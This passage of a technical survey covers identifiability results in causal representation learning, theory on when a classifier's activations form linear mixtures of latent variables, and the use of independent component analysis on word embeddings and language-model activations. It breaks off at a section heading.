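The proof uses the score, the gradient of the log-density. The log-density of the hidden variables is a sum with one term per variable, so the change in the score between two environments is the sum of the changes due to each target. Adding the changes for {1, 2} and {1, 3} and subtracting the change for {2, 3} leaves twice the change due to variable 1, so the analyst can calculate the score change for an intervention on variable 1 alone without performing that experiment. The cancellation works only if an intervention on a variable has the same effect on its equation every time, which is a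 strong requirement when the interventions are different drugs.

With soft interventions, Varici and colleagues recover each variable's ancestors, and each variable mixed with those ancestors. This matches the result for single-target interventions, so with infinite data, not knowing the targets doesn't make recovery any worse. *Identifying Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations from Multi-Node Interventions* also allows several targets, but uses a stricter type of intervention that holds its targets at constant values. It searches for the representation in which these interventions leave the sparsest trace.

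### Environments in which everything changes

Jin and Syrgkanis (2023), in *Learning Causal Representations from General Environments*, drop intervention targets and let every causal effect change in every environment, as long as the graph and the mixing stay the same. They prove that d environments are enough to recover the complete graph of a linear model if at most one disturbance is Gaussian and the strengths of the effects vary freely. For a variable with m direct causes, this means that the lists of m strengths from the different environments must not all lie in a space of fewer than m dimensions (a single point if m = 1, a line if m = 2).

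It may seem odd that this recovers the graph when soft interventions could not tell a chain from a chain with an extra arrow. Take the chain z2 = a·z1 + e2 and z3 = b·z2 + e3, and replace z2 by z2* = z2 + c·z1. Then

z3 = b·z2* − bc·z1 + e3,

so the chain now appears to have a direct arrow from z1 to z3. But if b changes between environments, the strength of the apparent arrow changes in exact proportion to it. Jin and Syrgkanis assume that the strengths of real arrows don't move in such lockstep, and this excludes the disguised model.

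The variables themselves are only partly recoverable. A parent of z is a direct cause of z, and it *surrounds* z if it also directly causes everything that z directly causes. A method can recover z only up to an unknown mixture with its surrounding parents. In the chain, z1 has no direct effect on z3, so it does not surround z2, and z2 can be separated from it. If an arrow were added from z1 to z3, z2 could no longer be separated from z1. If a variable causes nothing, all its parents surround it, so it remains mixed with all of them. This is a drawback when the variable of interest is the final outcome of a process.

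Jin and Syrgkanis also prove that no method can remove this ambiguity in their setting, even if every environment is a soft intervention on a single variable. In the worst case, the number of such interventions needed to recover the variables up to this ambiguity grows with the square of d, whereas d environments are enough if each changes all the equations. Broad, uncontrolled differences between data sets can therefore be more informative than targeted soft interventions.

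Nonlinear causal equations can also help. Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing*, cite an earlier result that one soft intervention per variable recovers the whole graph if the equations are sufficiently nonlinear and the mixing is linear. Their own result allows almost any smooth, invertible mixing, with nonlinear equations and additive Gaussian disturbances. The variables again remain mixed with their surrounding parents, and the result requires more environments. For five hidden variables that all directly depend on one another, one of its conditions alone requires 21 environments, compared with five in the linear case.

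### CREATOR

Jin and Syrgkanis's algorithm, LiNGCReL, runs ICA in each environment and matches disturbances across environments by the shapes of their distributions. Each disturbance must therefore keep the same distribution in every environment, and no two may share one. Chen, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement*, argue that real data often violate both requirements, since different laboratories have different kinds of noise while readings from one laboratory share the same kind. Their algorithm, CREATOR, removes both requirements, but d must still be known, and there must be at least d environments, at least d sensors, and no more than one Gaussian disturbance in each environment.

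CREATOR matches disturbances by causal order instead. Return to the two-sensor example and suppose that the effect of z1 on z2 is 1 in the first environment and 0.5 in the second. Up to scale, ICA returns the weights (1, 0) and (−1, 1) in the first, and (1, 0) and (−0.5, 1) in the second. Only (1, 0) extracts a disturbance in both. The reason is that z1 has no causes and so equals its own disturbance, up to scale, in every environment. The full algorithm is as follows:

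1. Run ICA in each environment and pool all the weight vectors it returns.
2. For each vector, compute the signal it extracts in every environment, regress the readings on that signal, and measure the dependence between the signal and the residuals with HSIC, the criterion that detects any form of dependence.
3. Choose the vector with the least total dependence. It extracts a variable without causes.
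4. Subtract that variable's influence from the readings in every environment, and return to step 1 until all d variables have a place in the causal order.
5. Regress the disturbances on the recovered variables in each environment. Keep an arrow only if its coefficients vary across environments in a way that the coefficients of later variables in the order cannot reproduce.
6. Separate the variables further. The weights that extract a variable contribute to its own equation and to the equations of everything it directly causes, so look for the combinations common to all of these.

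In the example, the vectors (−1, 1) and (−0.5, 1) point in different directions, which confirms the arrow from z1 to z2. Step 6 can't separate z2 from z1, because z2 has no effects whose equations would narrow the choice.

Chen and colleagues compared the two algorithms on models with two, three, five and seven hidden variables. For each size, they drew 50 random models and generated either d or 2d environments with 1,000 samples each. The disturbances had different distributions across environments in one setting and met LiNGCReL's requirements in the other. CREATOR recovered both the graph and the variables more accurately in both settings and at every size. The second setting is more informative because the difference there cannot come from a violation of LiNGCReL's assumptions.

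Their score for the variables allows for mixing with surrounding parents. A perfect score therefore means that the method did as well as the theory permits, but it may still have left some variables mixed. When they weakened the causal effects by multiplying them by factors between 0.005 and 0.5, the estimated order contained substantial errors. The later steps all depend on that order, so weak effects are a problem for the whole method. They also ran CREATOR on the hidden states of several language models.

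### Sensor patterns that replace interventions

Sometimes we have only one environment but know something about the sensors. In the two-sensor example, every model that fits has the form G′ = H(I − B′). Suppose we know that each sensor records only one hidden variable. If z1 affects z2 with strength b, then G′ has rows (1, 0) and (1 − b, 1), so the second sensor records a single variable only if b = 1. If the arrow runs the other way, at least one sensor always records both variables. Only the true model therefore satisfies the restriction.

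A pure child of a hidden variable is a sensor that depends only on that variable. *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* lists several earlier results based on pure children. In linear models with non-Gaussian disturbances, two pure children per hidden variable are enough to identify the whole model, even if the sensors are noisy. If every sensor is a pure child, a method from 2006 identifies the graph except for the direction of some arrows, which conditional independence cannot determine. For discrete variables, it can be enough that no two hidden variables affect exactly the same sensors.

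Such patterns are realistic for questionnaires, where a psychologist can write several questions about one trait, but much less realistic for EEG, where each source's signal reaches many electrodes.

### Noisy readings and a known graph

Apart from some of the work on pure children, these results assume sensors without noise and unlimited data. In *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations*, Wu, von Kügelgen and Blei (2026) instead estimate the hidden variables from a limited number of noisy readings, x = Gz + ε, assuming the analyst already knows the causal graph and the targets of each intervention. The noise ε is Gaussian with the same variance σ² at every sensor.

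Their approach is empirical Bayes, which learns the typical distribution of the hidden values from the data and uses it to correct each estimate. Suppose that a signal y is a hidden value plus noise, and that f is the density of y. Tweedie's formula gives the best estimate of the hidden value, in terms of mean squared error, as

y + σ² · (d/dy) log f(y).

If both the hidden value and the noise are normal with mean zero and variance one, y has variance two and the formula gives y/2, so a reading of 3 gives an estimate of 1.5. If an intervention has reduced the hidden variable's variance to 1/4, the same reading gives 0.6, because a large reading is now more likely to be due to noise. Knowing which environment a sample comes from therefore helps in estimating the hidden value.

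The algorithm assumes that the columns of G are at right angles to one another. This resembles MERLiN's assumption, except that the sources may reach the sensors with different overall strengths. Starting from a guess at G and σ², it repeats these steps:

1. Project the readings onto the columns of G, which gives one noisy signal per hidden variable.
2. Estimate the gradient of the log-density in every environment. To need fewer samples, let each variable's part depend only on its own signal, the signals of its direct causes, and whether it is a target.
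3. Apply Tweedie's formula to estimate the hidden variables.
4. Update G and σ² by maximum likelihood.

The restriction in step 2 is an approximation. Even if z1 affects z3 only through z2, the signal for z1 still carries information about z3 that a noisy reading of z2 misses.

The main simulation had four hidden variables in a nonlinear chain, 100 sensors, and 2,000 samples per environment. Each environment was defined by a perfect intervention on one variable. Over 40 runs, the versions that used the true graph, or every arrow consistent with the causal order, estimated the hidden variables most accurately. Ignoring the intervention labels made the estimates less accurate, but they were still better than those from principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions of greatest variance.

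The second experiment used real measurements of 11 proteins in human immune cells under nine conditions. Wu and colleagues treated the protein levels as the hidden variables and mixed them into 100 simulated readings. The empirical Bayes versions roughly halved the median error in the hidden variables compared with principal component analysis and a version that didn't correct for noise. But these simpler methods and the version that ignored intervention labels had the lowest median errors for the mixing matrix. The interventions targeted only six of the 11 proteins, which may explain why the labels helped so little. So most of the improvement in this test seems to have come from removing noise rather than from causal knowledge. The method also can't discover a graph, and Wu and colleagues say it should not be read as a way of learning causal structure.

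### Data available and ambiguity remaining

The results in the table are for d hidden variables, mixed linearly in the same way in every environment. Unless otherwise noted, there are at least d sensors and their readings are noise-free.

| Data available | Hidden graph | Hidden variables |
|---|---|---|
| One environment, no restriction on the mixing | Any acyclic graph fits | Only the disturbances, if non-Gaussian |
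| One environment, two pure children per hidden variable, non-Gaussian disturbances | Complete | Separate, but with sensor noise |
| Observational data and one perfect intervention per variable | Complete | Unknown order and scale |
| The same with fewer than d sensors, non-Gaussian disturbances | Complete | Mixing matrix up to order and scale, but not the values |
| Observational data and perfect interventions on d independent sets of unknown targets | Complete | Unknown order and scale |
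| Observational data and one soft intervention per variable, linear equations | Ancestors, and sometimes more if non-Gaussian | Mixed with ancestors |
| Observational data and soft interventions on d independent sets of unknown targets | Ancestors | Mixed with ancestors |
| At least d environments with freely varying effects, linear equations, non-Gaussian disturbances | Complete | Mixed with surrounding parents |
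| Noisy readings, with the graph and targets known and the columns of G at right angles | Given in advance | Unknown order and sign, plus estimation error |

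## When a network's activations are a linear mixture of latent variables

EEG recordings are linear mixtures because electric fields from different patches of cortex add up at each electrode. No similar physical law guarantees that a neural network's activations are a linear mixture of latent variables. An image depends nonlinearly on what it shows. For example, adding the pixels of two photographs gives a double exposure, not a normal picture of both objects. The network then applies many nonlinear layers to the image.

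Even so, the result can be close to additive. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) added an image network's activations for a picture of an elephant to its activations for a picture of a pink ball. The sum resembled the activations for a picture containing both. Over ten such examples, the resemblance was well above a baseline based on how similar the two separate pictures were. Adding the pictures' pixels instead did no better than the baseline. One explanation is that the network's last step is linear, so training makes the network undo the nonlinearity of the images.

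### How a linear readout constrains the activations

Consider a classifier whose inputs depend on n latent variables z, such as the size and position of an object. Let h(z) be the activation of its last hidden layer, which has m dimensions. The classifier multiplies h by a table of weights U to get one score per class. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, assume that the true class probabilities p have the same form as the model's probabilities q:

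p(y | z) = softmax(W\*z)
q(y | z) = softmax(Uh(z)).

They also assume that different values of z always give different inputs, so that a flexible enough network could work out z. The argument then has three steps:

1. Training minimises the cross-entropy, the average of −log q for the correct class. This equals a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between p and q, which is zero only if they agree. If the layer is wide enough for q to match p, the best solution therefore has q = p.
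2. Dividing the probabilities of two classes cancels the total in the softmax. The log of the ratio for classes y and y′ is (w_y − w_y′)·z in the true process and (u_y − u_y′)·h(z) in the model, where w_y and u_y are rows of W\* and U. The two must be equal for every pair of classes.
3. Each pair therefore gives a linear equation relating h to z. With enough pairs, these equations determine every part of h that the readout uses, as a linear function of z.

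Suppose three classes have true scores 0, z1 and z2, and a trained model computes their scores as 0, h1 + h2 and h1 − h2. Comparing the second and third classes with the first gives h1 + h2 = z1 and h1 − h2 = z2. So h1 = (z1 + z2)/2 and h2 = (z1 − z2)/2, however nonlinear the earlier layers are. Another training run could produce a different readout and mixture. The analyst therefore faces a blind source separation problem with an unknown mixing matrix.

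If there were a third neuron that the readout ignored, it could compute z1² or anything else without affecting the loss. Zhou and Klindt's general result allows for this. Let n′ be the rank of W\*, which is the number of independent directions in z that affect the class probabilities. If m is at least n′, every optimal solution has the form

h(z) = Az + ν(z), with UA = W\* and Uν(z) = 0.

The matrix A has rank n′, and ν(z) is the part that has no effect on the readout. If the class probabilities depended only on z1 + z2, then n′ would be one and the layer would only have to represent the sum. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect the layer to linearly represent properties that are irrelevant to the labels.

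It also doesn't require the latent variables to be independent. If they cause one another, A corresponds to G in the previous section, and even a perfect ICA of the activations would not determine the causal graph.

### From nonlinear ICA to supervised learning

The argument grew out of nonlinear ICA, which tries to recover sources from nonlinear mixtures. Assuming the sources are independent is not enough to identify them, because many different nonlinear transformations produce independent outputs. In 2016, Hyvärinen and Morioka showed that a network could recover the sources by learning to tell which segment of a time series each sample came from. Zimmermann and colleagues proved a related result in 2021 for contrastive learning, in which a network learns to match altered versions of the same input.

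*Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues, 2024) extended these results to ordinary classification with human-chosen labels. In its model, the latent variables lie on a sphere and cluster around one point per class. In simulations with 100 classes, a linear map from the activations explained 99.8% of the variance in the latent variables when there were five, 97.2% when there were ten and 82.1% when there were 20. With five latent variables packed tightly around the class centres, it explained only 65.5%. The theorem holds in all these settings, so the lower figures reflect how hard it is to reach the ideal solution with finite data and training.

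They also trained networks on benchmark images for which the latent variables are known. Linear predictions from a convolutional network's activations had correlations of 0.71 to 0.99 with properties such as position, size and elevation. Some of these properties were already easy to predict from the pixels. In one data set, linear predictions from the pixels had a correlation of 0.92 with horizontal position. Object size in another data set is better evidence of what the network learned, because the correlation rose from 0.21 for pixels to 0.99 for activations.

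### Too few dimensions

Reizinger and colleagues' theorem assumes that the layer has as many dimensions as there are latent variables. Klindt and colleagues point out that this conflicts with superposition, which requires more features than dimensions. Zhou and Klindt's result partly resolves the conflict, because it requires m to be at least n′, not n. A layer can therefore be an exactly linear mixture of more latent variables than it has dimensions, provided the labels depend on no more than m combinations of them. Zhou and Klindt also prove that sparse latent variables can then be separated under a further condition on the mixture.

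If m is smaller than n′, they prove that the best encoder is generically nonlinear, meaning that exceptions require special coincidences in the weights. The proof supposes that a linear encoder is optimal and derives a contradiction. With too few dimensions, a linear encoder must send some direction of z to zero, even though the true class probabilities change along it. A nonlinear encoder could adjust its activation at each point separately, so the linear one can be optimal only if no such adjustment helps at any point. Along the lost direction, the true probabilities change as exponentials with different rates, and the readout can balance them at every point only if it treats all classes alike. But then the model always predicts equal probabilities, and a simple linear model can do better, so the encoder was not optimal.

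The three-class example illustrates the distortion. The true scores are again 0, z1 and z2, but the layer now has a single neuron h with readout weights 0, 1 and −1. For each input, the best h makes the difference between the predicted probabilities of the second and third classes match the true difference. With z1 = 0, this gives h = 0.65 at z2 = −2 and h = 0.81 at z2 = −4. A linear encoder would have doubled h, but h never exceeds about 0.83, however low z2 falls.

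Zhou and Klindt tested the threshold in simulations with eight latent variables, all relevant to the labels, and 64 classes. They gave the layer 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 dimensions and compared a linear encoder with a nonlinear one, using ten random seeds for each combination. Below eight dimensions, the nonlinear encoder matched the true probabilities more closely for all three distributions of latent variables. At eight and ten dimensions, both encoders had a KL divergence near zero. The simulations confirm that a linear encoder is no longer optimal below the threshold, but a lower loss doesn't measure how far the better encoder is from linear.

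This threshold could matter for language models. GPT-2 chooses the next token (a word or part of a word) from about 50,000 possibilities, using activations with far fewer dimensions. The rank n′ for natural language is unknown and could be larger than the model's width. If it is, theory implies some distortion in the situation where superposition seems most necessary.

### When single neurons represent single latent variables

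Recovery up to a linear map leaves most neurons responding to several latent variables. Such mixing isn't necessarily superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, note that rotating features with perpendicular directions also produces neurons that respond to several features. But researchers have also found neurons that respond very selectively, including one in the human brain that responded to the actress Jennifer Aniston. Zhou and Klindt give conditions under which every neuron represents exactly one latent variable:

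- There are as many neurons as latent variables, and the labels depend on all of them.
- The latent variables are non-negative. Within each class they are independent and follow exponential distributions, with the same total entropy in every class. All classes are equally common.
- Activations are non-negative, and their total variance within classes is fixed.
- Among the solutions with the lowest loss, training chooses the one with the least energy, meaning the smallest average squared activation.

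The earlier theorem gives h = Az, with no additional term because the readout uses every dimension. The entries of A must be nonnegative, because a negative entry would produce a negative activation for some allowed value of z. The choice among the remaining mixtures then depends only on how their energy differs.

For example, let z1 and z2 be independent exponential variables with mean and variance one, and let a neuron compute a·z1 + b·z2. Its energy is its variance plus its squared mean, or a² + b² + (a + b)². If the variance is fixed at one, a neuron that represents only z1 has energy 2, and one that mixes the two equally has energy 3. Mixing increases the energy because the means of non-negative variables add up. If b could be negative, z1 and −z2 would have opposite means, and mixing them equally would reduce the energy to 1. The energy penalty therefore favours separate neurons only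 when combined with the sign constraint.

In simulations with five latent variables, networks recovered the variables almost perfectly up to a linear map, with or without non-negative activations. Separating the individual variables was harder. Without weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, only three of ten networks reached a mean correlation coefficient (MCC) of 0.90 within a million training steps, but all ten did with a weight decay of 0.03. Zhou and Klindt then used this setting as a reference and relaxed the assumptions one at a time.

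| Change to the reference setting | MCC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.994 |
| Entropy differs between classes (standard deviation 2 nats) | 0.662 |
| The same, with a constant added to each class score | 0.962 |
| Latent variables dependent within classes (copula correlation 0.5) | 0.968 |
| Log-normal instead of exponential distributions | 0.668 |
| Activations allowed to be negative | 0.968 |
| No weight decay | 0.829 |
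| Sign of each latent variable flipped with probability 0.1 | 0.770 |
| Sign of each latent variable flipped with probability 0.5 | 0.049 |

Five of the eight changes lowered the MCC substantially, to 0.829 or less. After the other three, the networks still separated the variables well, even though the proof no longer applied. For instance, when activations could be negative, networks trained with weight decay still represented the variables in nearly separate neurons. Weight decay penalises weights rather than activations, so it isn't quite the energy constraint in the proof.

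### Comparisons between networks and brains

If two systems recover the same latent variables in single neurons, the most interpretable neurons in one should have counterparts in the other. Zhou and Klindt tested this prediction by comparing each neuron's automated interpretability score with its strongest correlation to any neuron in the other system. The two measures were positively related in all 12 comparisons between four vision models. The relation was weaker among three small language models, GPT-2, Pythia-70m and TinyLlama.

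They also used recordings from the inferior temporal cortex (a visual area) of two macaques that had seen the same 3,200 images. The correlation between interpretability and the best match was 0.158 for the 110 neurons of one animal (p = 0.099) and 0.135 for the 58 neurons of the other (p = 0.31). Neither correlation is statistically significant, and each would explain less than 3% of the variance.

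Even a strong relation could have other explanations. A neuron with noisy responses is hard to interpret and correlates poorly with everything else, so differences in noise alone could produce a positive relation in the brain data. In artificial networks, similar architectures and training data could produce similar neurons even if neither network has recovered the variables that generated the data.

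### Is there a true set of latent variables?

The theorems assume that a definite set of variables generated the data. Zhou and Klindt call this assumption the largest gap between their theory and reality, and suggest that whether such a set exists may be a philosophical question that no data could settle. Klindt and colleagues offer a weaker reading, in which the latent variables are properties that some function can compute from the input, leaving out irrelevant detail. They argue that the theory works equally well on this reading.

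Either way, the result depends heavily on the assumption that the true scores are linear in z. The part of the activation that a softmax readout uses is always a linear function of the model's own log-probability ratios, whatever the data. The theorem connects this part to meaningful variables only by assuming that the ratios are linear in those variables. But if the ratios are linear in z, they are also linear in any invertible linear mixture of z, so the labels can't determine which variables are the real ones. Identifying them requires some other property, such as sparsity, independence or the effects of interventions.

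The simulations with flipped signs show what happens when the linear assumption fails. If every sign is random, the class probabilities depend only on the absolute values of the latent variables. By the same argument, the network should then recover |z1|, |z2| and so on. The absolute value of a variable with a random sign is uncorrelated with the variable itself, which would explain why the MCC was only 0.049, when a linear mixture of five uncorrelated variables would score at least 0.2. The networks may have recovered variables other than z well, despite the low score.

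### Is nearly optimal good enough?

The proofs also assume that training finds the global optimum, where the model's probabilities exactly match the true ones. Real training only gets close. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that two models can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence between their output distributions and still have activations that are far from linearly related.

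This is because KL divergence gives little weight to unlikely classes, whereas the argument relies on the log-ratios for all of them. Suppose one model gives an image probabilities of 0.999 for cat, 0.00099 for dog and 0.00001 for ship, and another model swaps the last two probabilities. The KL divergence is only about 0.0045, but the log-ratio of dog to ship changes from 4.6 to −4.6. Similar cases often arise in language models, because only a few next tokens are plausible in most contexts.

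Nielsen and colleagues built pairs of models, with the class vectors rearranged in the second. As they lengthened these vectors, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 for linearly related activations, never rose above 0.001.

They saw a milder version in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. One network placed trucks between cars and ships, while another placed them between cars and horses. Their test losses were almost equal, at 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation was only 0.55. The KL divergence between the two was about 1.1, so this is evidence that equally good models can have different representations, but not that models with nearly identical outputs can. The layer also had only two dimensions. Ten classes can depend on up to nine directions, so linear recovery might have failed even with perfect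 training.

Other results are more encouraging. In Nielsen and colleagues' experiments on simple artificial data, wider networks were more similar to one another in both their probabilities and their activations. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) proves that if the differences between two models' log-probabilities are small enough, their representations must be close to linearly related. A small KL divergence gives the same guarantee only if no class probability can fall below some minimum. We should therefore check the probabilities of unlikely outputs as well as the loss before applying these theorems to a trained model.

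They would still apply only to the layer that feeds the softmax. An earlier layer has no linear readout of its own, so comparing log-ratios gives no direct information about it. Nielsen and colleagues describe identifiability for earlier layers as an open problem.

### Next-token prediction

A language model also ends in a softmax, with tokens as the classes. But the concepts behind a text, such as its language or topic, are often discrete, and a passage may leave them uncertain. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, model text in this way and prove that, under certain conditions, the final representation is approximately

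h(x) ≈ A[log p(c | x)] + b,

where x is the text so far and the square brackets hold one entry for each possible combination of concepts c. The representation is thus a mixture of log-probabilities, not of the concepts themselves. For two texts that differ in a single two-valued concept, the difference in h is roughly a multiple of a fixed direction. This would explain why the step from "man" to "woman" resembles the step from "king" to "queen", and why linear classifiers can detect many concepts.

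The theorem requires that the text so far and the next token together almost determine the concepts, and that the probabilities of the concepts change little between certain tokens. Twenty two-valued concepts have more than a million combinations, which A must compress into a few thousand dimensions. The theorem alone doesn't guarantee that each concept can be recovered after this compression.

Liu and colleagues tested the theory on Llama, Pythia and DeepSeek models, using pairs of words that differ in one of 27 concepts. For each concept, they computed the average difference between the paired representations and also trained a linear classifier. As predicted, each classifier's weights lined up much more with the difference for its own concept than with the differences for other concepts. But this test is fairly easy to pass, because the classifiers and the differences came from the same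 pairs, and unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually close to perpendicular.

Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, ask instead what two language models must share if they give exactly the same next-token probabilities. The models' representations may differ in dimension, and parts of them may not affect any output. Marconato and colleagues prove that the representations are linearly related only after projection onto the parts that do. They also show that, under suitable conditions, either all such models or none of them have a given linear property, such as the step from "easy" to "easiest" being parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest". This could explain why different models share linear properties, but not why those properties arise.

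### Curved features and combinations

Some properties don't fit on a line. Suppose that a network has to classify the direction θ in which an object points, and that the true score for the class centred on θ_y is

κ cos(θ − θ_y) = κ cosθ cosθ_y + κ sinθ sinθ_y.

This is linear in cosθ and sinθ but not in θ. The argument about log-ratios therefore predicts that the activations will trace a circle or an ellipse in a plane. No single direction in activation space represents the angle. The layer is still a linear mixture of cosθ and sinθ, but these aren't separate causal variables, because nobody could change the object's direction without changing at least one of them, or set the two independently.

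Reizinger and colleagues mention an earlier network that represented rotation by sines and cosines, and cite work by Engels and colleagues (2024) on latent representations that are not linear. Reizinger and colleagues left periodic variables out of their benchmark tests because they may lie on curved surfaces in activation space, so the high correlations they found don't measure how common curved features are. A search for single directions would at best break a curved feature into pieces, while a causal test that allows arbitrary nonlinear maps has other problems.

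Combinations of objects pose another difficulty, which Klindt and colleagues call the binding problem. If a network represented "a blue triangle and a red square" by adding its representations of "blue", "triangle", "red" and "square", it would get the same sum for "a blue square and a red triangle". A network that can tell the two scenes apart must represent more than this sum. It could, for example, have separate features for "blue triangle" and "blue square", and its activations could still be a linear mixture. But the number of features would then grow with the number of combinations, and the features would no longer be the simple properties the analyst set out to find.

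## Running independent component analysis on language-model activations

If a layer's activations are close to a linear mixture, ICA is an obvious method to try on them. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) apply it to three small language models: GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. They fit ICA to each layer separately and get at most one component per dimension. Earlier attempts to use ICA on language models had worked well on word embeddings but less well on activations.

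### Word embeddings

A word embedding is a fixed vector for each word, learned from the contexts in which the word appears. In *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings*, Musil and Mareček (2022) ran ICA on 512-dimensional embeddings. To check whether a component had a consistent meaning, they showed annotators the four words with the most extreme values on one side of it, plus an intruder word from another component. The annotators spotted the intruder in 42% of tests for ICA components and 31% for the original dimensions, where chance would give 20%. Most components seem meaningful on only one side, and the researchers tested both, so even good components could not score much above 50%. The components also combine sensibly. Multiplying each word's values on the sound and animal components gives the highest products for words such as "growl", "barking" and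 "purr".

People can see a theme in a list of words that has none, so agreement between separate analyses is better evidence that a component is meaningful. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, analysed seven languages separately and used translations to match the components. Many matched closely, including those for first names, ships, countries and plants. But with the ICA axes lined up, the nearest foreign word was the correct translation of an English word only 19% of the time, compared with 85% for a linear map fitted to known translations and 1% for principal components.

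### A weak baseline for sparse autoencoders

Activations are harder to analyse than embeddings because the same word produces a different activation in each context. *Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, an early comparison on the small language model Pythia-70M, reported that ICA directions in one layer were no more interpretable than single neurons.

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) compared the methods across all of that model's layers. GPT-4 wrote a description of the text that activated each direction, and GPT-3.5 used the description to predict the direction's activity on other text. Each direction's score was the correlation between its predicted and actual activity. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) generally scored highest. ICA was the best of the other methods and did about as well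 as the SAE in layer 4.

One of the researchers later explained, in the comments on *Sparse autoencoders find highly interpretable directions*, that they had found no working ICA software for graphics processors. They used a slower standard program and gave it 10 to 50 times less data than they gave the SAEs. Liu and Han put more weight on the fact that standard FastICA often fails to converge on these activations.

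Poor convergence is a more plausible explanation than a shortage of data, but it is untested because Liu and Han did not repeat the Pythia comparison with their improved procedure. A shortage of data is probably not the main reason, because Cunningham and colleagues ran ICA on about four million 512-dimensional activations, whereas Liu and Han used one million with up to 2,304 dimensions.

### Why meaningful directions may look non-Gaussian

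Many meaningful properties apply to only a few tokens. Suppose that a feature is on for a fraction p of tokens and off for the rest. Its excess kurtosis is

1/(p(1 − p)) − 6,

which is 95 for a feature that is on for one token in 100 and 295 for one token in 300. A random direction mixes many features, so by the central limit theorem its values should look roughly Gaussian, with a kurtosis near zero. One of the components that Liu and Han found in GPT-2 Small responds to the word "after" and has an excess kurtosis of 298. Kurtosis is a poor guide to more common properties, however. At p = 0.21 the formula gives zero, the same value as for a Gaussian variable.

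Liu and Han measured the kurtosis of activations along random directions, the directions of public SAEs, and ICA components. In all three models, random directions were close to Gaussian, SAE directions were clearly less Gaussian, and ICA components were the least Gaussian. ICA searches for non-Gaussian directions, so its result only confirms that the search worked. The SAE result is more informative because SAE training does not explicitly reward kurtosis. But it does reward sparse activity, and sparse variables tend to have high kurtosis, so the two methods partly select for the same property.

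Kurtosis is only weakly correlated with interpretability. Cunningham and colleagues give the correlation as 0.24 in one place and 0.15 in another. Even at the higher value, kurtosis would explain less than 6% of the variance in their interpretability scores.

### The fitting procedure

Liu and Han work mainly with the residual stream, the running total to which each block of the model adds its output. For each layer, the procedure is as follows:

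1. Run the model on a collection of documents, and record the layer's activations at one million randomly chosen tokens. Each activation reflects the text before that token, up to 1,024 tokens.
2. Divide each activation by its length.
3. Subtract the mean and whiten the result.
4. Run FastICA with the log cosh function, updating all components at once. Start with as many components as the layer has dimensions.
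5. Check how much each component still changes between iterations. Accept the layer if every change is below 0.0001.
6. If some components are still moving when the iterations run out, accept the layer as long as 95% have settled. Keep the others but mark them as unstable.
7. If fewer than 95% have settled, halve the number of components and fit the layer again. Stop if even 16 components fail.

Step 2 divides each activation by its length because a few tokens produce extremely long activations, which can dominate the averages that FastICA relies on. However, this division can violate ICA's assumption that the sources are independent. If x = As, dividing by the length of x gives A(s/‖x‖). The mixing matrix is unchanged, but all the sources now share the factor 1/‖x‖, which can make them dependent even if they were independent before.

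The table shows how many of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers met the acceptance rule at the first attempt, and the total number of iterations.

| Acceptance rule | Original activations | Activations divided by their length |
|---|---|---|
| Every component must settle | 2 layers, 3,492 iterations | 8 layers, 3,107 iterations |
| 95% is enough if the strict rule fails | 6 layers, 2,954 iterations | 10 layers, 2,741 iterations |

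Together, the two changes raised the number of accepted layers from two to ten and cut the iterations by 21.5%. Two of the ten layers passed only because the rule was looser. The improvement was smaller with 100,000 activations, where the standard method succeeded on seven layers and the two changes raised this to nine. Dividing by length added no layers at that sample size.

Even if a run converges, a second run from another random start may find different components. Musil and Mareček compared runs on word embeddings and found that a large proportion of the components in one run had a close match in the other. The same check would be useful for activations, particularly with later versions of the software. *ICA Lens for google/gemma-2-2b*, a set of fitted components released after the original work, lists 2,304 components and 50 iterations for each of the model's 26 layers. The identical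 iteration counts suggest that the software ran for a fixed number of iterations instead of using the acceptance rule above. The successful procedure for GPT-2 Small used an average of 228 iterations per layer.

### Reading a component and writing it back

Each component has a reading direction and a writing direction. The reading direction is the vector of weights that turns an activation into the component's score. The writing direction is the change in the activation when that score rises by one and all the others stay the same.

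If K is the whitening matrix and W the rotation that FastICA finds, the scores for a centred activation x are

s = Rx, with R = WK.

The rows of R are the reading directions, and the columns of its pseudoinverse, D, are the writing directions. When there are as many components as dimensions, D is the ordinary inverse of R.

The two differ whenever the writing directions are not perpendicular. Suppose that the first component writes along (1, 0) and the second along (0.6, 0.8). An activation (x1, x2) then has scores

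s1 = x1 − 0.75·x2
s2 = 1.25·x2.

The reading direction for s1 is (1, −0.75), because the weight on x2 has to cancel what the second component adds to x1. Adding (1, 0) to the activation raises s1 by one and leaves s2 unchanged. Adding the reading direction instead would raise s1 by 1.56 and lower s2 by 0.94, so an experimenter who used it to strengthen one property would also weaken the other. MERLiN's electrode weights likewise differ from a source's pattern on the scalp, because they have to cancel the other sources.

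Liu and Han therefore use the reading map to find the text that activates a component, and the writing map to change activations and compare ICA with SAEs. When a layer has fewer components than dimensions, the scores describe only part of the activation, and the writing map can't rebuild the rest.

### What the components respond to

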